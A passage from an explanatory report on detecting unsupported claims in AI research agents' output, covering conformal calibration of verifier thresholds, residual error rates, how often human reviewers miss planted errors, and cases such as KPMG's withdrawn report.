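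### A threshold that limits the miss rate

Goo and colleagues address the problem by choosing the threshold from human-labelled examples, using a method called conformal prediction. AttrScore gives each citation a score s between 0 and 1, and a low score means the passage probably doesn't support the claim. The system flags every citation with a score at or below a threshold τ. They aim to choose τ so that the miss rate is at most α.

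The method starts from n citations that people have labelled unsupported, called the calibration set, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Now take a new unsupported citation. If it is the same kind of case as the n calibration citations, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The system catches it if it falls in one of the lowest k positions, which has a probability of

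k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

So the probability of a miss is at most α. This holds for any verifier and any distribution of its scores. A bad verifier needs a higher threshold, so it flags more supported citations.

Suppose the calibration set has ten unsupported citations, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.62, and the miss rate must be at most 20%. Then k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth-lowest score, 0.48. A new unsupported citation is missed only if its score ranks in the top two of 11 positions, which has a probability of 18%. A threshold of 0.41 would catch exactly eight of the ten calibration citations, but it would miss a new one in three of the 11 positions, or 27% of the time.

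The bound applies to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can miss more. A bound of 0.5% requires at least 199 unsupported citations in the calibration set. With 199, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and there is still a 37% chance that it misses more than 0.5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 598 citations, the same number as in the table above.

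Goo and colleagues tested the method on QASA, a set of questions about research papers, with 1,375 supported and 1,375 unsupported pairs. Over repeated random splits, thresholds set to catch 90%, 94% and 98% of unsupported citations caught those same percentages in the held-out data. With a calibration set of 25 examples and a target of 90%, the method caught 92%, while the uncorrected threshold caught 85%. With 200 examples, the difference between the two was almost gone.

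The amount of human review needed looked small. At the 90% target, the system flagged 2.5% of citations in the simplest set-up, 3.3% with OpenScholar and 6.1% with PaperQA2. The system first tries to repair a flagged citation by searching the agent's other passages for one that supports the claim. On QASA, a plain keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. In the agents' real answers, however, most flagged claims had no supporting passage.

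### When real errors are harder

The guarantee depends on new unsupported citations resembling those in the calibration set. Goo and colleagues made their unsupported QASA examples by pairing a claim with a different passage from the same paper, a mismatch that is usually easy to recognize. AttrScore gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. It gave SciFact's unsupporting passages, which are about the same topic as the claim, an average of 0.50. When the researchers applied the QASA thresholds to SciFact, the promised miss rates no longer held.

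| Promised miss rate | Miss rate on QASA | Miss rate on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 6% | 6% | 56% |
| 2% | 2% | 39% |

SciFact has only 71 of these harder cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the 63% still starts at 52%. The proof fails because a harder error is more likely to score above the threshold, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any position. In the small example, errors that typically scored around 0.5 would escape detection more than half the time.

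Choosing the threshold from the harder cases restores the 90% catch rate, but the system then flags about 46% of all the agents' citations. The earlier figure was only a few percent, partly because the calibration errors were easy to catch.

Goo and colleagues expect real errors to be easier to detect than SciFact's, whose passages contradict the claim, and harder than QASA's. This is plausible but untested. Other detectors had more trouble with claims that a source never mentions than with claims that it contradicts, so SciFact may not be the hardest case.

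The paper recommends recalibrating for each new system by having people label at least 200 of the citations that the detector flags. But this brings back the verification bias that the method was meant to avoid. Flagged citations all score below the current threshold, so the new calibration set would contain none of the errors that the detector missed, and the new threshold would be too low. The calibration set has to come from a random sample of all the system's citations, including those the detector accepted. At 5% prevalence, people would have to label about 4,000 citations to find 200 unsupported ones.

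## When is a detector with a known miss rate good enough?

How low a detector's miss rate needs to be depends mostly on how often the agent makes unsupported claims and how much harm a missed claim does. A miss rate of 15% may be fine for internal notes but dangerous for drug doses.

### From a miss rate to the errors left in a report

If somebody fixes every unsupported claim that the detector flags, the residual rate is the prevalence p times the miss rate m.

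Suppose a research report makes 200 claims, 5% of which are unsupported, and a detector misses 15% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones.

| | Average number of claims |
|---|---|
| Unsupported before the check | 200 × 5% = 10 |
| Caught and fixed | 10 × 85% = 8.5 |
| Missed | 10 × 15% = 1.5 |
| Supported but flagged | 190 × 5% = 9.5 |

The residual rate is 0.75%, which sounds small. But the reader of a report often cares whether it contains any unsupported claim at all. If claims are independent, the probability that a report of N claims contains none is

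(1 − pm)ᴺ = 0.9925²⁰⁰, or about 22%

Nearly four reports in five still contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95% of reports to have none, the miss rate would have to be about 0.5%. Of the detectors described so far, only VeriFin has test results that support such a low rate. It accepted none of 600 incorrect financial claims, but it only compares financial claims with filed data.

Independence is a doubtful assumption because one unsupported claim often leads to others. If missed claims always came in groups of five, for example, reports would average 0.3 groups each, and about 74% of reports would have no missed claims. The average would still be 1.5 missed claims per report, but they would all be in the other 26% of reports, with at least five in each.

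### When unsupported claims are rarer

A weaker detector can be adequate if the agent makes fewer unsupported claims to begin with. The table keeps the report at 200 claims.

| Prevalence | Clean reports, no detector | Clean reports, 15% miss rate | Miss rate needed for 95% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 13% | 74% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 86% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 97% | 26% |

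When 0.1% of claims are unsupported, a detector can miss a quarter of them and still meet a standard that would require a miss rate of 0.5% if 5% of claims were unsupported. Shorter reports also help. If reports had 20 claims instead of 200, 86% of them would contain no unsupported claims that the original detector missed.

When unsupported claims are rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct, because the number of false alarms stays about the same. At 5% prevalence, 8.5 of the 18 flags in an average report are correct. At 0.1%, only about one flag in 60 is correct, and a person who reads dozens of false alarms in a row may well stop reading the flags.

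Prevalence can also change after a developer has chosen a detector. If people start giving the agent more obscure questions, or its search tool stops working, the same miss rate will leave more errors undetected.

### What a missed error costs

A target such as "95% of reports clean" is arbitrary unless it reflects how much harm an error does. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check a claim against its source and always reaches the right verdict. If the harm from letting an unsupported claim through is also measured in minutes, checking is worthwhile when that harm, multiplied by the probability that the claim is unsupported, exceeds five minutes. For the report above, this rule gives the following results.

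| Claim | Probability that it is unsupported | Worth checking if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 47% | 11 minutes |
| No detector used | 5% | 100 minutes |
| Passed by the detector | 0.8% | 10 hours |

In this example, checking only the flagged claims is enough if a missed error wastes less than about ten hours of somebody's time. If it wastes more, a person should also check the claims that passed. Checking the flagged claims takes an hour and a half per report, while checking all 200 claims would take nearly 17 hours. If the person catches only half of the errors, all three figures in the last column would double.

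Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar rule for whole drafts. Suppose that a draft contains a defect with probability q, and that finding a defect takes κ minutes on average. Fixing it takes R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q ÷ κ and then saves c − R minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if

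q > κ ÷ (c − R)

With Lijo's figures of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the limit is 0.85%. Even a report with a 5% chance of containing an error would be worth checking for about nine minutes. If an error wasted 90 minutes instead of 600, the same report would not be worth checking. The rule assumes at most one important defect per draft, so it suits nearly clean drafts better than drafts that average 1.5 important defects.

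These calculations measure an error by the minutes it takes to correct, which makes sense only if someone can correct it. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of IT and engineering staff by the monitoring company Splunk, which suggests that many teams already take this into account. They commonly let agents tune alert thresholds, which takes a minute to reverse, but about a quarter of respondents never let an agent write new code. If an agent is about to make a payment or delete a database, a check has to come before the action, and the time it would take to correct the text is a poor measure of the harm.

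A missed error also does more harm when more later claims depend on it. If three conclusions rest on a wrong figure, missing the error leaves four bad claims. When time for checking is short, a developer should therefore start with the claims that support the most others.

Whether a miss rate is acceptable also depends on how much text the detector checks. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and 44% of those hallucinations to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. A detector with a 15% miss rate would leave about one serious hallucination undetected per 1,000 sentences, or about ten a day in a hospital whose system wrote 10,000 sentences a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that errors at rates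 like these escape notice in individual notes but still add up.

### When the misses are the worst errors

A misspelled name and an invented drug allergy count equally in an overall miss rate, even though missing one can do far more harm than missing the other. For example, nine of the ten unsupported claims in a report might each waste 10 minutes if missed, while the tenth would waste 1,000.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
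|---|---|---|
| Minor errors missed | 10% | 16% |
| Grave errors missed | 60% | 6% |
| Overall miss rate | 15% | 15% |
| Average cost of misses per report | 609 minutes | 74 minutes |

Both detectors have the same miss rate, but detector A's misses do eight times as much harm as the other's. A developer therefore needs a separate miss rate for serious errors.

Real detectors may resemble A. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* classified 19 hallucinations in summaries from a Japanese hospital. Five of the 6 fabrications were major, compared with 5 of the 12 errors of context, though these numbers are too small to establish a difference in severity. Fabrications often add something the source never mentions, and detectors tend to miss such claims more often than contradictions.

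Omissions are a bigger gap, because a detector that examines the claims in a report has nothing to flag when an important fact is missing, and its miss rate doesn't count omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI judges notice omissions in clinical notes. Eight judge designs, all given the consultation transcript, scored notes containing one planted error and the same notes without it. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Two models had graded 151 of the 293 missing facts as critical.

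Rewording the judges' instructions didn't solve the problem. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, missing nearly two-thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar weakness after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the systems may have raised many while catching the 93.

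*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal drafting, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, because nothing in the text points to a missing precedent. Fox and colleagues' partial success shows that this claim is a little too strong when the source is a single transcript. It is more convincing for open-ended research, where nobody has a complete list of what the report should contain.

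### Flags that nobody acts on

The residual rate of p × m assumes that every correct flag leads to a correct repair. If only a share a of them do, the rate becomes

residual rate = p × [1 − a(1 − m)]

In the 200-claim report, if people or agents properly repair 80% of the correctly flagged claims, 3.2 unsupported claims remain, compared with 1.5 if they repair all of them. If nobody acts on the flags, all ten remain, however good the detector is. Xie and colleagues saw almost this result when their checking layer could detect planted claims but not block them.

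A repair can fail because an agent ignores a flag or deletes a wrong figure without supplying the right one. It can also fail because a person dismisses a correct flag, which is easy to do when about half of the flags are wrong.

### How many errors people catch

Many developers rely on a person as the final check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But people also miss errors, and their miss rates vary at least as much as those of automatic detectors.

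In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed a set of automatic checks, so the error was visible. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

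| Silent defects | Found and fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after participants saw their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants missed 61% of the silent defects. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed few of the misses. Advanced programmers did better but still missed 43%. The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, but those rows contain few cases and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

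Wrong advice can also mislead experts about things they normally judge well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

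*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports a much better result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who reviews a note on their own patient knows what was said, and a garbled word is often easy to see. Someone reading an agent's research report usually has neither advantage. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors in such reports.

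Invented citations have also passed professional reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a lawyer who filed a document without noticing that some of the cases it cited didn't exist. The trial court didn't notice either, and relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. A report found more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). These examples show that reviewers miss invented citations, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many the reviewers caught.

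### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI". It withdrew the report in June 2026 after several organizations, including UBS and the UK's National Health Service, said it had described their use of AI incorrectly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and invented citations, examined the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It found that only five accurately pointed to real sources, 28 had a paraphrased title or a made-up detail, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 sources it could identify, 12 supported the report's claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not. One citation for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents led to a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

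GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the organizations' own complaints are separate evidence that some of the claims were wrong. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool introduced the errors, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed. It is also unknown what checks KPMG carried out, so the safeguard that failed can't be identified. Still, the case shows that unsupported claims can stay in a large firm's published report for months, even when opening the cited page would expose some of them.

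### How workload and trust affect reviewers

Careful checking takes time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing which passage supports which sentence takes the most effort in checking a research report. They propose measuring this "audit effort" when evaluating research agents. An agent that links each claim to the exact passage supporting it could make human review faster without being more accurate itself. In Lijo's model, faster checking also lets fewer errors through, because it becomes worthwhile to look for less likely ones.

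Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review was probably better at identifying which of its answers people should check.

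Trust affects how much checking people think is worthwhile. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes, so overestimating the rate does less harm than underestimating it. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking figures against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less sharply than an AI reviewer given explicit costs.

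The evidence that prompting people to think harder helps them catch errors is mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, while others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, without reporting a higher mental load. But the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, so their advantage over people who received no prompt could be chance. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked.

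### Can a detector make people less careful?

An imperfect detector can remove most errors and still do harm if people stop looking for the rest. Let h be the share of unsupported claims that a reader misses without a detector, and h′ the share that the reader misses among those the detector has passed. The detector reduces the number of errors if

m × h′ < h

If the reader stops checking altogether, h′ is 100% and the detector has to miss a smaller share of unsupported claims than the reader did. The table applies this to a report with ten unsupported claims, assuming that somebody fixes every correctly flagged claim and that a reader who stays careful misses the same share as before.

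| Errors left, of 10 | Reader who misses 61% | Reader who misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Detector that misses 15%, reader stays careful | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Detector that misses 15%, reader stops checking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Detector that misses 85%, reader stops checking | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A detector with a miss rate of 15% helps a reader like the average participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, even if it makes that reader completely careless. The same detector could leave a very careful reader slightly worse off. A detector that misses 85%, about the share GPT-5 missed in the mental-health study by Hussain and colleagues, would make both readers worse off if they relied on it. The second row is rather optimistic, because the claims a detector misses may also be the hardest for people to catch.

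It is less certain how much detectors reduce vigilance in practice. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main study, some of the 12 people said they checked an AI's work less after it had done well several times. In the main study, participants often accepted faulty code that had passed the automatic checks. But every task had such checks, so the study can't show whether a pass made people less careful. A developer can find out by giving reviewers the same flawed reports with and without the detector's verdicts, and counting the errors that remain.

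### What AWS recommends

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to compare an agent's output with its source material before storing it in memory, and to have a second model review high-stakes output (*AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*). If a check finds a hallucination, the system should mark everything the agent stored during that session for rechecking and warn the agents that use that material. These steps address the problem of flags that nobody acts on, at least between agents.

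The page doesn't give a tolerable miss rate. It tells developers to match the threshold, which is the minimum score for how well the source supports the output, to each agent's "risk profile". Safety-critical work should have a higher threshold, which flags more output, and creative tasks a lower one. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show developers how many unsupported claims get through, since the same threshold can produce very different miss rates on different material.

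AWS also advises developers to review the log of detected hallucinations regularly and adjust their thresholds. But this log omits the hallucinations that the detector missed, and none of the page's ten steps includes checking a random sample of the outputs that passed.

Many organizations seem to lack this information. In the Splunk survey of 2,050 professionals, 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer, while 56% said they couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 14% gave both answers.
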